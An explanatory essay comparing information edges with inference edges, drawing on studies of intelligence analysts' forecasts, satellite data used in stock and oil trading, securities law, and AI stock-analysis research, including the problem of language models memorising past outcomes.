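Analysts normally write reports, usually in words like "likely" or "we cannot rule out", rather than trade on a prediction market. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) tested such reports against the analysts' prediction market. Both sides had access to classified material, so the study provides little evidence about the value of secrets, but it is relevant to how well analysts use them.

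The researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports and turned them into questions for the market. Each report reflected the consensus of experts from several agencies. In a fictional example, a report warns that one group might confront another's militia, and the question is whether, before a certain date, a clash will kill at least 100 people within a week. Five experienced analysts then read the reports and estimated the probability that each report implied. They also gave their own probabilities before and after reading.

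The market price was on average 0.302 away from the outcome (0 or 1), while the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports were 0.416 away. The reports were older, so the market could have been more accurate because it had more recent news. Stastny and Lehner checked this in two ways. The market's lead was smaller for questions posted long after the report came out, although more recent news should have made it larger. And when readers adjusted a report's implied forecast for current events, the average error fell only to 0.394.

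These checks make it unlikely that newer information explains the whole gap. But as Stastny and Lehner acknowledge, the market's traders may still have had more evidence between them than any report's authors.

Mandel (2019) argues in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* that the study's results mostly reflect its readers rather than the reports. Readers had to state their own forecasts and then set them aside when judging what the reports implied, which is hard to do. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their own forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they attributed to the reports. Readers also disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their estimates of the implied probability differed by 50 percentage points or more.

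Mandel also calculated Brier scores that the original paper had left out.

| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading | 0.194 |
| Report, as the readers understood it | 0.252 |
| Report, adjusted for current events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view after reading | 0.150 |

Individual analysts were thus about as accurate as the market before they opened the report. This result depends on the measure, since the analysts' own views were clearly less accurate than the market by Stastny and Lehner's absolute error (0.371 for the analysts). The Brier score is the better measure, because absolute error rewards people for rounding their beliefs to 0 or 1.

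The 0.150 average is doubtful, so it is weak evidence that reading the reports helped a lot. Its published standard deviation, 0.355, is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. A standard deviation that large would require nearly every updated forecast to be 0% or 100%. Stastny and Lehner found that updated forecasts were better in 113 cases and worse in 91, which is not a significant difference. However, in 37 cases a reader moved away from the report's conclusion, and 32 of those moves were improvements, so the reports seem to have contained useful evidence that their authors had misjudged.

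Mandel's criticism is convincing where it concerns the reports. A vague sentence has no exact probability, and the study can't separate errors in the reports from errors in reading them.

Both sides did poorly. Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. Always answering 18% would have given a Brier score of about 0.15, and always answering 30% would have given about 0.16, both better than the market's score. Nobody knew this rate in advance, and the researchers thought the questions unusually hard. Still, the analysts as a group expected far too many of the events to happen. Events that the market put at around 70% happened 4 times out of 15. This is an error of inference, and more classified information would not obviously have corrected it.

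### Canadian forecasts that were accurate but too cautious

Intelligence analysts can do much better than this. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, so nobody had to interpret verbal estimates. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged whether the forecast events had happened.

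The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. Always forecasting the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. The researchers left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes or vague wording, but counting either kind with neutral values raised the score only to between 0.09 and 0.10.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts hedge because they must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials.

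Hedging of this kind is easy to repair. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability f with

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1−f)ᵃ)

where any a above 1 moves the forecast further from 50%. With a = 2.2, the value that worked best, a forecast of 75% becomes about 92%. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. By the study's own breakdown of the score, this would lower the Brier score from 0.074 to about 0.060 without any new evidence. The gain might be smaller on new forecasts, because the researchers chose a using the same data on which they tested it.

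The 0.074 can't fairly be compared with the 0.23 of the American analysts' market, because the questions were different and some of the Canadian ones look easy. For example, one forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and a careful newspaper reader might have given the same estimate. No outsiders answered the Canadian questions, so the study can't show how much of the accuracy came from classified evidence.

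### Why more information may not help

Ignatius's column quotes Tetlock as saying that too much information can overwhelm analysts and make their forecasts worse. The classic evidence for a similar effect comes from horse racing. In the early 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic showed eight experienced handicappers, people who assess horses' chances for betting, a list of 88 facts found on a typical past-performance chart. Each chose the 5 facts he would most want to have, then the 10, 20 and 40. Slovic then gave them data from 40 past races, with the names removed, and had them predict each race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about each horse.

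As the handicappers got more data, their average accuracy stayed the same. Two improved, three got worse and three didn't change, but all eight became steadily more confident. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, retold the experiment in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) to argue that once analysts have the minimum they need for an informed judgment, more data generally makes them more confident but not more accurate.

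The experiment is weaker evidence against the value of secret information than it may seem. The handicappers first received the facts they considered most useful, so the later facts were less useful by their own judgment, and all of them came from the same kind of chart. An intercepted order to attack, by contrast, would be among the most useful facts about a war. The Canadian analysts also had plenty of information, but they were too cautious rather than too sure. Perhaps having to defend a forecast to a manager counteracts the effect that Slovic found.

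Secret information may cause a separate problem if people trust it too much. In the first of three experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014), people recommending which foreign political candidates to support gave more weight to information when it was secret. In the second, people rated government documents as relatively better when they were supposedly secret. The third again found higher ratings for a secret document. The researchers wrote in The New York Times, in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, that one of their experiments used two policy papers from 1995 about whether the US should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries, and that people also thought decisions wiser when the same supporting information was labelled secret.

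The blog Sources and Methods (2013) notes in its summary of the paper that secret information is sometimes better, so trusting it more is not always a mistake. It is a mistake to judge the same content differently because it is labeled secret. An analyst who does this might let a weak intercept outweigh a strong newspaper report, and the extra inference error would offset some of the advantage of having more information. Ruhl thinks this may help explain the analysts' results. That is plausible but untested, because the experiments measured opinions of documents rather than the accuracy of forecasts.

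### Questions that the news cannot settle

Access to classified information gave the analysts no visible edge on questions that public events would later settle. Secrets would be expected to matter least on these questions, because events such as elections, treaties and open fighting often leave plenty of public evidence beforehand. Questions in the analysts' market were normally resolved using outlets such as the BBC, Reuters and The Economist, and a tournament open to the public needs questions whose answers the public can see.

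Much intelligence work concerns things that stay hidden even after they happen. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that forecasts are only some of the estimates that agencies produce. For example, a US intelligence estimate in 2007 judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme. The uncertainty was about something that had already happened, and a source inside the programme might have removed most of it, while an outsider with excellent judgment would still have had little evidence. The same could be true of a planned surprise attack, which its planners try to keep secret. A fair comparison of people with and without clearance would need questions like these, with answers that emerged years later, and estimates that both groups recorded at the time.

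## Satellite counts of cars in retailers' parking lots: an edge from data that others lack

Secret intelligence is closed to outsiders, but any stock market investor with enough money can buy evidence that most others lack. Retailers report their results every three months, and their share prices often move sharply when they do. An investor who can tell that fewer people have been shopping at Target can sell its shares before the bad news comes out.

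Investors call this kind of evidence alternative data, meaning data about a firm from sources other than its own reports and price history. Examples are card payments, social media posts and satellite images. Researchers writing in Asia Times counted more than 500 companies selling such data in 2017, up from fewer than 50 in 1996.

Counting cars to judge a shop's sales is an old idea. Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over parking lots to do it. In 2011 a company called RS Metrics began selling investors daily counts taken from satellite images. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2024) studied the effects in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*.

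### From a satellite image to a trade

At 11:03 a.m. on 19 September 2016, a satellite photographed a Target store in Richmond, California. RS Metrics, which counts cars with software and has people check the counts, reported that 146 of the 540 parking spaces were full. It had images of 1,210 Target stores from both that quarter and the same quarter a year earlier. The average counts for those stores add up to 156,977 cars in 595,340 spaces. That is a fill rate of 26.4%, down about 2% from 26.9% the year before.

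The full dataset has 4.7 million daily observations of 67,078 stores belonging to 44 US retailers, from 2011 to 2017. The satellites pass over only between late morning and early afternoon, can't see underground lots, and covered 58% of the average retailer's stores. Sellers negotiate the price privately, but Katona and colleagues put it at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, before the cost of processing the data.

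The counts help predict sales. When the growth in a retailer's fill rate was one standard deviation higher, its same-store sales growth was 0.8 percentage points higher, after allowing for past sales growth and the share price. The effect is modest, and past sales growth, which every trader already knew, was about five times as strong a predictor. But only traders who bought the data knew the counts.

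Katona and colleagues then tested a simple trading rule. Each quarter, the rule was to buy shares in the 25% of retailers whose lots had filled up most and sell short the 25% whose lots had emptied most. (A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price.) Over the three days around the earnings report, shares of the retailers with fuller lots beat the market by 1.6%. Shares of those with emptier lots trailed it by nearly 3%, after subtracting the fee for borrowing them.

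Any single trade was still close to a gamble, because the correlation between the change in a retailer's fill rate and the share price reaction to its report was only 0.12. The counts therefore accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in reactions.

A rough calculation shows why the data suited large investors. The rule would have made about 23 trades a year on each side. With a million dollars in each trade, the average gain would have been about 1.1 million dollars a year, before trading costs and the price of the data. With 10,000 dollars in each, it would have been about 11,000 dollars, a small fraction of what the data cost. These returns come from a simulation on past prices, not from actual trades.

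### Short sellers, individual investors and prices

Other evidence suggests that some investors did use the data. When fewer cars were parked in a retailer's lots, short selling of its shares rose sharply in the five trading days before the report. Individual investors, meanwhile, bought more of these shares than they sold. They couldn't simply copy the short sellers, because the public figures on short positions came out only twice a month and with a delay.

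To test whether the satellite data caused this, Katona and colleagues compared the change at retailers after RS Metrics began covering them with the change at similar retailers it didn't cover. Short sellers became better at anticipating bad news. After coverage began, a one-standard-deviation rise in short selling before a report was associated with a return 2.4 percentage points lower at covered retailers than at the others. Individual investors became worse at it, since the same rise in their net buying was associated with a return 2.6 points lower.

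The cost of trading a share, measured by the effective spread, also rose by 19% in the weeks before reports. Economists expect this when some traders know more than others, because whoever takes the other side of a trade wants compensation for the risk of losing to someone better informed. The increase was largest for small, young and volatile retailers.

The finding about individual investors is the least certain. Katona and colleagues had to guess from the exact price of each trade whether an individual had made it, and a later experiment found that this method misses about 65% of individuals' trades. The researchers got similar results when they varied the method. RS Metrics also chose which retailers to cover, and other kinds of alternative data may have covered some of the comparison firms.

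Share prices hardly moved before the retailers' earnings reports, so other investors did not quickly learn from the price what the data showed. Katona and colleagues found no detectable change, on average, in how early prices reflected the news. An improvement appeared only three years after the data went on sale.

### Why the edge shrinks without disappearing

Even with competition between traders, prices can reflect costly information only in part, as Grossman and Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If the price already reflected everything in the satellite data, nobody would pay for the data. But if nobody paid, the price would reflect none of it, and the first person to buy the data would make a profit.

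In their model, a share pays u = θ + ε. A trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price. They can only estimate θ from it, because random changes in the supply of shares also move the price.

As more traders pay, the advantage of paying falls for two reasons. The price gives away more of what the informed traders know, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed ones to profit from. The market settles when paying and not paying are equally attractive, which happens when

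Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac)

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. The left side is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees only the price, divided by the uncertainty that remains for someone who bought the data. All the traders in the model draw perfect conclusions from what they see, so this ratio measures a pure information edge. If ac is 0.05, the uninformed face about 10.5% more variance than the informed. If the data become five times cheaper, they face only 2% more.

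Competition therefore reduces the edge to a level that just repays the cost of the data, and the edge falls further if the data get cheaper. The model doesn't show how fast this happens, because it describes a market in which everyone has already adjusted. The speed depends on how quickly others buy the data. A competitor, Orbital Insight, began selling car counts to investors in mid-2015. *Displaced by Big Data?* (Bonelli and Foucault, 2024) reports that the company put them on Bloomberg terminals, the screens that many professional investors use, in 2018. Katona and colleagues' data end in 2017, so anyone trading on car counts now would probably earn less than the returns they found.

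### When clouds block the satellites

Oil prices have absorbed satellite data much more quickly. Fortune (2017) reported that traders were using satellite images of the storage tanks at Cushing, Oklahoma, to estimate oil stocks before the government published its weekly figures. Many of these tanks have roofs that float on the oil. The tank wall casts one shadow on the roof inside and another on the ground outside. The inner shadow is tiny when the tank is full and widens as it empties, until it is as wide as the outer one, so comparing the two shows how much oil is left.

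Clouds hide the shadows, so *Eye in the sky* (Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon, 2019) used cloudy weeks to test what happens when traders lack satellite data. It covered ten places that hold about a third of US oil stocks, and counted a week as cloudy if even its clearest day was cloudy. About a quarter of weeks were. Each Wednesday the government announces how much oil was in storage the previous Friday. If traders already have a good estimate from satellites, the announcement should hardly move the price.

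Between 2014 and 2018, when announced oil stocks were one standard deviation higher than expected, the oil price fell by 0.51% to 0.55% in cloudy weeks. In clear weeks it fell by 0.05% to 0.10%, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Between 2007 and 2011, when few traders had satellite estimates, the price response did not differ significantly between clear and cloudy weeks. That makes it unlikely that clouds affected the price in some other way, such as through demand for oil.

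This is unusually good evidence, because the weather removes the data more or less at random. But the study measures the effect on the whole market, not any one trader's gain. The size of the effect is also a little surprising, because Orbital Insight's estimates were wrong by an average of 26 million barrels, which is large compared with a typical weekly change in US oil inventories. The explanation may be that the error stays the same from week to week and so cancels out when traders look at changes. The same method gave weaker results for manufacturing in China, where most of the differences between clear and cloudy months were not statistically significant.

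Oil prices may have reflected the satellite data sooner than retail share prices did because more people were using the data. Oil is the largest commodity market, and several companies sold estimates of the same oil inventories. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the price is more informative when more traders are informed.

### Fund managers who lost their advantage

Professional investors without the data could lose out too. Bonelli and Foucault studied about 4,000 actively managed US mutual funds between 2009 and 2020. They scored each share a fund held by subtracting its weight in the whole market from its weight in the fund, then multiplying the difference by the share's later return after removing the effect of general market movements. If a share is 1% of the market but 3% of a fund, and it then returns 10 percentage points more than the market's movements would predict, the fund scores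 0.2 percentage points for that pick.

After RS Metrics began covering a retailer, funds' scores for its shares over the following year fell by 0.11 points compared with other shares in the same funds. This is about a third of a standard deviation, enough to eliminate the funds' previous lead in these retailers. The fall was four to five times larger for funds based near a retailer's headquarters or its main cluster of stores, and 10 to 20 times larger for funds that specialised in the industry. Funds that appeared to use quantitative methods, and so were more likely to have bought the data, were hurt less.

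The managers who lost most may be as good at their jobs as before. A manager who lives near many of a retailer's stores may still know just as much about it, but once other traders act on car counts, the price already reflects part of that knowledge. An edge in a market depends on what the price already reflects, so one trader's new evidence can reduce the value of another's old evidence.

The results suggest that much of the managers' knowledge overlapped with the car counts. If they had known about something quite different, such as the prospects of a new product, more accurate prices could have helped them by removing some of the other uncertainty. Instead, many of them left, and the number of funds holding a covered share fell by about 20% compared with other shares. Some moved into similar retailers that RS Metrics didn't cover.

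Bonelli and Foucault also found that prices reflected more information before earnings reports once coverage began, whereas Katona and colleagues found no such change on average. The results may well be compatible, because Bonelli and Foucault's data run three years longer and Katona and colleagues saw an improvement after three years. Bonelli and Foucault couldn't see which funds had bought the data, which is a weakness of their study.

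### Better short-term forecasts and worse long-term ones

Car counts help predict a retailer's sales this quarter but are of little use for predicting how it will be doing in five years. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard argue in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (2021; published in The Journal of Finance in 2024) that most alternative data are likewise useful mainly for short-term forecasts, and that they can make long-term forecasts worse.

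In their model, an analyst forecasts a firm's short-term and long-term earnings. Long-term earnings are β times short-term earnings plus a separate part, which comes from sources such as new products and needs its own research. The more effort the analyst puts into one task, the harder the other becomes. When short-term information becomes easier to get, she shifts her effort towards it and learns less about the separate part. Knowing more about short-term earnings also improves her long-term forecast through β, so that forecast gets worse only if β is small or doing both tasks at once is hard.

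Dessaint and colleagues tested this on US analysts' forecasts from 1983 to 2017. For each analyst, they measured the share of the variation in earnings across the covered firms that the forecasts explained. For forecasts one year ahead, this share rose from about 60% in 2000 to about 70%. For forecasts five years ahead, it fell from about 40% to about 30%.

Much else changed over those years, so the trend alone proves little. Stronger evidence comes from StockTwits, a social network for investors that started in 2009 and grew at different rates for different firms. Analysts who covered firms that attracted more StockTwits users became better at forecasting less than a year ahead and worse at forecasting more than two years ahead, by similar amounts. The gap between short-term and long-term accuracy widened most for analysts who covered many firms, as expected if limited attention is the cause.

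Extra evidence never raises the lowest error a forecaster can achieve, but only if she keeps the evidence she already had. If Dessaint and colleagues are right, the analysts gathered less long-term evidence because they were busy with the new data. Gaining an information edge on one question can therefore leave a forecaster with less evidence about another.

### Whether counting cars is information or inference

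A fund that bought the car counts had an information edge over one that didn't. RS Metrics itself is harder to classify. Its competitors bought images from the same satellites, and anyone standing in a parking lot can count the cars. The hard part was counting them every day for tens of thousands of stores, which took computer vision and human checkers. If two companies have the same images and only one can turn them into accurate counts, that company has an inference edge.

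The same number can be a conclusion for the company that sells it and evidence for the fund that buys it. The distinction between gathering information and making better inferences still holds, but applying it requires specifying whose edge is meant.

The buyers also needed skill. A fund received millions of counts for individual stores and had to turn them into a forecast for each retailer, then judge how much of that forecast the stock price already reflected. Quantitative funds had smaller losses, which is consistent with skill mattering, although they may also have been more likely to buy the data. Separating the contribution of the data from that of skill would require an experiment that gave skilled and unskilled funds either raw images or finished counts, and no one appears to have run one. AI stock analysts limited to public data are a cleaner test of skill in processing information.

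Grossman and Stiglitz's argument applies whether the cost c pays for images or for people who can analyse them, but the distinction affects how the edge ends. The advantage of having the counts disappears once everyone has them, while investors who use them better than others can still have an edge.

### Where securities law draws the line

US securities law restricts some information edges but leaves inference almost entirely unrestricted. Insider trading rules forbid trading on material non-public information when doing so breaches a duty, such as an executive's duty to shareholders. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, a company that deliberately gives material non-public information to some analysts or investors must publish it at the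 same time.

Under the "mosaic" doctrine, analysts may still combine public information with non-public details that are each too minor to be material, even if the conclusion is material. If a retailer's finance chief tells one analyst that sales have fallen by 4%, the company has to tell everyone. An analyst who works out the same figure from job advertisements, shop prices and a harmless remark about delivery times may trade on it.

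The legal line between permitted and prohibited trading does not exactly match the line between inference and information. Car counts are valuable information that most investors can't see, yet funds can generally buy them legally, because the sellers photograph what is visible from above and breach no duty to the retailers. Katona and colleagues compare the counts' effect on other traders to that of inside information. The law targets information obtained through a breach of duty or a company's favouritism, and it permits a large information edge that someone paid for.

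In 2021 the SEC brought its first case against a seller of alternative data, App Annie, which sold estimates of mobile apps' downloads, usage and revenue. According to Proskauer's *SEC Brings First Enforcement Action Against Alternative Data Provider* (2021), App Annie offered companies a free tool for tracking their own apps. The SEC (2021) found that App Annie got these companies' confidential figures by promising to combine them and remove names before feeding them into a statistical model. But from late 2014 to mid-2018, it used the raw figures to adjust the model's estimates and make them more valuable to trading firms. It also suggested ways to trade on the estimates before earnings reports.

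App Annie paid $10 million, and its co-founder Bertrand Schmitt paid $300,000 and accepted a three-year ban from running public companies. Neither admitted or denied the findings. They were charged with fraud for deceiving both the companies and the customers, not with insider trading. App Annie had told its customers that the estimates came from a sophisticated model, which would be an inference edge, but some of their value came from confidential data. A trading firm that saw only the estimates would have struggled to tell the difference.

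## AI stock analysts limited to public data: an edge from processing

If an AI with no satellite images or other private data picks better shares than fund managers who can read the same material, the likely reason is that it processes that material better. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes a test in which Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh let an AI adjust the portfolios of about 3,300 US mutual funds, using data from 1990 to 2020.

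### Adjusting 3,300 funds every quarter

The AI was a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and averages their predictions. It started with data from 1980 to 1990 and learned how 170 variables related to later share returns. The variables all came from public sources and included interest rates, credit ratings and the tone of companies' earnings calls. According to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), the researchers retrained the AI every year, adding new data to the old.

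Each quarter, the AI sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance. Where possible, it then swapped shares with poor prospects in each fund's actual portfolio for similar ones with better prospects. It sold especially bad holdings and put the money in an index fund, which tracks the market. In all, it changed about half of the holdings, while keeping features such as the fund's level of risk. The researchers recorded the result, reset the portfolio to the manager's actual holdings, and repeated the exercise the next quarter.

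The managers beat their benchmarks, portfolios of similar shares, by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI's changes added another $17.1 million, and it outperformed 93% of the managers. In another version of the study, *The Trading Value of Public Information*, the AI added $12.7 million to the managers' $2.6 million and outperformed 90% of them. The exact gain evidently depends on how the researchers set up the simulation, but it is large in both versions.

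### Why this is mostly an inference edge

The AI mostly used simple variables, such as a firm's size and the dollar value of trading in its shares, and got its results by combining them in complicated ways. DeHaan and his colleagues had expected it to rely on sophisticated variables.

They conclude that public information is free to obtain but expensive to process. A sensible manager would have hired more analysts and bought more computers to earn another $17.1 million a quarter, unless doing so cost at least that much. On this reasoning, the AI's gain is a minimum estimate of what the processing would have cost. The gain is nearly five times the $3.6 million that the average fund charged its investors each quarter.

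Few managers can have looked at all 170 variables for thousands of companies, so the AI probably had some evidence they never saw. But any manager could easily see a firm's size and trading volume. The managers mainly missed what to conclude from them, so the AI's edge came mostly from better inference.

Part of the AI's skill was choosing when to hold index funds instead of individual shares. McKenna (2025), in *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager*, reports that it improved most portfolios by making them less risky, replacing shares it rated poorly with index funds. When the researchers let it choose whole portfolios, it put an average of 42% into index funds and did just as well. An index fund can't beat the market, so switching to one helps only if the shares it replaces would have done worse.

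### How far to trust the $17.1 million

No manager could have bought this AI in 1990, because the random forest method dates from 2001 and computing was far more expensive then. Walsh writes that any investment firm could have done the same work by hiring enough quantitative analysts. DeHaan told McKenna that the study is a thought experiment in which the AI represents staff and technology that the managers couldn't afford.

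That works as a measure of the value in the public data, but it is less convincing as an estimate of the managers' costs, because people can only weigh a cost against a gain they know about. If nobody in 1995 knew that combining simple variables in this way would earn $17 million, the fact that nobody did it is weak evidence of what it would have cost.

Retraining the AI each year on past data kept it from learning from future prices, but the researchers could still use hindsight when they chose the method and the 170 variables. For example, Cooper, Gulen and Schill showed only in 2008 that the growth of a firm's assets helps predict its returns, so an AI given such a variable in 1990 benefits from later research. The problem is smaller here because the AI relied mostly on simple variables such as firm size, and researchers were already writing about the returns of small firms in the early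 1980s. A stricter test would add each variable only after someone had published it.

Future data can also get into a study by accident. In December 2023 the Journal of Financial Economics published a study in which machine learning picked mutual funds that beat the market by 2.4% a year after costs. Swedroe explains in *Machine Learning Can’t Pick Winning Funds* that this result came from a coding error that let in future data. The investment adviser IFA notes that the corrected models could still tell better funds from worse ones, but almost all of the profit came from betting against the worse ones, and investors can't sell mutual funds short. On this task, a random forest earned 3.00%, while elastic net, a much simpler statistical method, earned 3.58%.

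Trading costs matter too, since the AI replaced so many shares. *The Trading Value of Public Information* describes the AI as preserving each fund's costs as well as its style and risks. If the average fund charged about 1% a year, fees of $3.6 million a quarter mean that it managed roughly $1.4 billion. Replacing half of that means selling $0.7 billion of shares and buying $0.7 billion of others, so trading would have had to cost about 1.2% of the value traded to cancel the whole $17.1 million gain. Shares in large US companies cost much less than that to trade, though shares in small companies could cost more in the 1990s. Extra trading costs would therefore reduce the gain but probably not eliminate it.

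The most important limit is that the simulation gives the AI to one fund at a time, in a market where nobody else has it. Noh, one of the researchers, says that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool.

### What happened to funds that adopted AI

Hedge funds that used AI seem to have had an early edge that later faded. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, who looked for AI methods in the strategy descriptions of 7,896 US hedge funds. Before 2017, funds that used AI to make predictions and trading signals beat other funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or roughly 6% a year. In later years their lead was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the early adopters lost their edge too.

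These are real returns, so hindsight can't have inflated them as it can inflate simulated ones. AI funds also beat non-AI funds run by the same firm by about 0.35 points a month, which makes it less likely that AI funds did better simply because they belonged to better firms.

It is less clear why the lead faded. The AI funds do not seem to have crowded into the same trades, since the average correlation between two AI funds' returns was only 0.021, compared with 0.124 for two other funds. They also held only about $12 billion in 2024, so they can hardly have competed the profits away by themselves. Perhaps many other investors were using similar methods without mentioning them in their strategy descriptions. Most of the AI funds made broad bets on the economy rather than picking individual shares, so the advantage in deHaan's simulation might fade at a different speed.

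More recently, chatbots may have given some funds a new advantage. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 1.8% to 3.5% more a year than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk. Anyone could buy access to ChatGPT, but smaller, younger and less active funds did not gain significantly from it. Sheng and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to the AI specialists that the successful funds employed, which suggests that skill in using the tool was the scarce resource.

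### AI against human analysts

Mutual fund managers must follow rules about what they can hold, which complicates comparing them with an AI. Stock analysts, who work for brokers, simply publish predictions, including a target price, which is the share price they expect in 12 months. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an AI to make the same kind of prediction from public data, including company accounts, economic statistics, official filings, news and social media, but not the analysts' own forecasts. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) reports that the AI beat 54.5% of analysts' target prices from 2001 to 2018.

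In a 2022 draft with slightly different results, Cao and colleagues compared each of several methods with the analysts on about 820,000 forecasts. The methods all used the same kinds of public data and differed only in how they processed it.

| Method | Forecasts in which the analyst was closer |
| --- | --- |
| Lasso (a linear model that drops weak predictors) | 75.6% |
| Elastic net (a close relative of lasso) | 72.8% |
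| Support vector machine | 55.2% |
| Gradient boosting (trees that correct earlier trees' errors) | 47.1% |
| Random forest | 46.6% |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 46.5% |
| The last three combined | 44.1% |

Better processing thus turned a clear defeat into a modest win without any new evidence. The win is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers kept improving the AI until they were confident it could beat the analysts. But that doesn't explain why the simplest methods did so much worse than the analysts.

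The researchers also removed one group of inputs at a time and measured how much performance fell. Removing past earnings accounted for 23.7% of the total loss, and removing other facts about the firm, such as its profitability, accounted for 22.4%. The text of companies' filings accounted for 10.4% and past share returns for 9.5%. As in deHaan's study, most of the useful information was ordinary financial data.

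Much of the analysts' disadvantage may come from their incentives rather than their ability. Analysts have reasons to publish optimistic targets, because their employers want business from the companies they cover and the analysts want access to those companies' managers. Cao and colleagues trained a model to predict each analyst's error and subtracted the predicted error from the forecast. The corrected forecasts beat the AI 48.2% of the time, up from 44.2%, which closes 69% of the gap to 50%.

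The 69% figure shows how much of the gap the analysts could have closed without new facts about the companies. Bias may account for less than that, because the correcting model used all of the AI's public data and could also repair other mistakes, such as misreading a firm's accounts. The figure also doesn't separate poor judgment from good judgment that the analyst chose not to publish.

The roughly 7% of analysts who ranked in the more accurate half of their profession for five years in a row did about as well as the AI afterward, beating it on 49.9% of forecasts. Analysts overall also did better against the AI over time, though unevenly, winning 25.9% of forecasts in 2001 and 51.8% in 2010.

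The AI did best when a company had published a lot of material. Human analysts did best with small, rarely traded firms, firms in financial distress, and firms whose value lay in intangible assets, such as knowledge built up through research. Public accounts contain less information about such firms, so an analyst who knows the industry may have evidence that the AI lacks. With distressed firms, part of the AI's problem may also be inference, because few firms are in distress at any time and it had few examples to learn from.

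The analysts' forecasts did add something to the AI's. According to Alpha Architect, a finance research site, a version that also received analysts' forecasts beat the AI alone in 54.8% of cases. In the 2022 draft, this combination avoided 76% of the analysts' extreme errors and 32% of the AI's.

### Data is worth more to those who can process it

Cao and colleagues also studied what happened when alternative data, such as satellite counts of cars, became available for some companies. The AI did not receive this data. Analysts who covered those companies became more accurate relative to the AI, but the improvement was concentrated among those whose employers had been hiring people with AI skills.

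This suggests that the two edges multiply, meaning that each is worth more to someone who has the other. Write V for how well a forecaster does. The edges multiply if

V(new data, good processing) − V(old data, good processing) > V(new data, poor processing) − V(old data, poor processing).

In Cao and colleagues' results, the left side is clearly positive and the right side is much smaller. Another possible explanation is that brokers with AI staff were also more likely to buy the data, so the other analysts may have lacked the data rather than the ability to use it.

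In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2026) controlled both the data and the processing. They trained a neural network on nearly all the public data they could collect and measured how closely mutual funds' trades matched its signals. The funds that matched most closely outperformed the others by 2.4% to 3.0% a year, though some of them may have reached the same trades without machine learning. The full model did more than twice as well as either a linear version or one trained on less data.

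Removing either the data or the processing loses more than half of the gain, so the two losses add up to more than 100%. That could not happen if the data and the processing contributed separately, unless a linear model with less data had a negative gain. The share credited to information therefore depends on which is counted first, as in the worked example with evidence A and B.

Automated processing can also lead investors to gather more evidence. *AI Automation and Effort Allocation* found that after hedge funds began downloading official filings automatically, they took part in more companies' earnings calls, which was associated with higher returns. Automating the routine reading apparently left people more time to ask questions. But investors may gather more of some kinds of evidence and less of others. Huang and You (2026) found that mutual funds that adopt AI turn towards short-term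 information, much as Dessaint and colleagues found with analysts who got alternative data.

### When a language model remembers the outcome

The AIs in the deHaan and Cao studies learned only from data the researchers gave them. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on a large part of the internet. If a researcher gives a model trained in 2024 a company's 2018 accounts and asks how its shares will perform in 2019, the model's training data may include what happened. The model then has an information edge over an analyst working in 2018, but this looks like an inference edge because both seem to be working from the same accounts.

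Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu argue in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that testing a model on years covered by its training data cannot show whether it is skilled, because an accurate forecast could come from either skill or memory. They found that models could recall exact economic and financial figures from those years, even when told to ignore everything after a certain date. Hiding company names and dates did not prevent this either, because the models could work them out from small clues.

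How much this inflates results varies a lot. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text up to a certain date with versions also trained on later text. Trading signals from the study's own chat model had an average return of 0.283% without the later text and 0.330% with it, about a sixth higher. Another model's average return rose from 0.059% to 0.097%, while a third kind of model did not benefit. These models were fairly small, and larger ones can usually memorize more.

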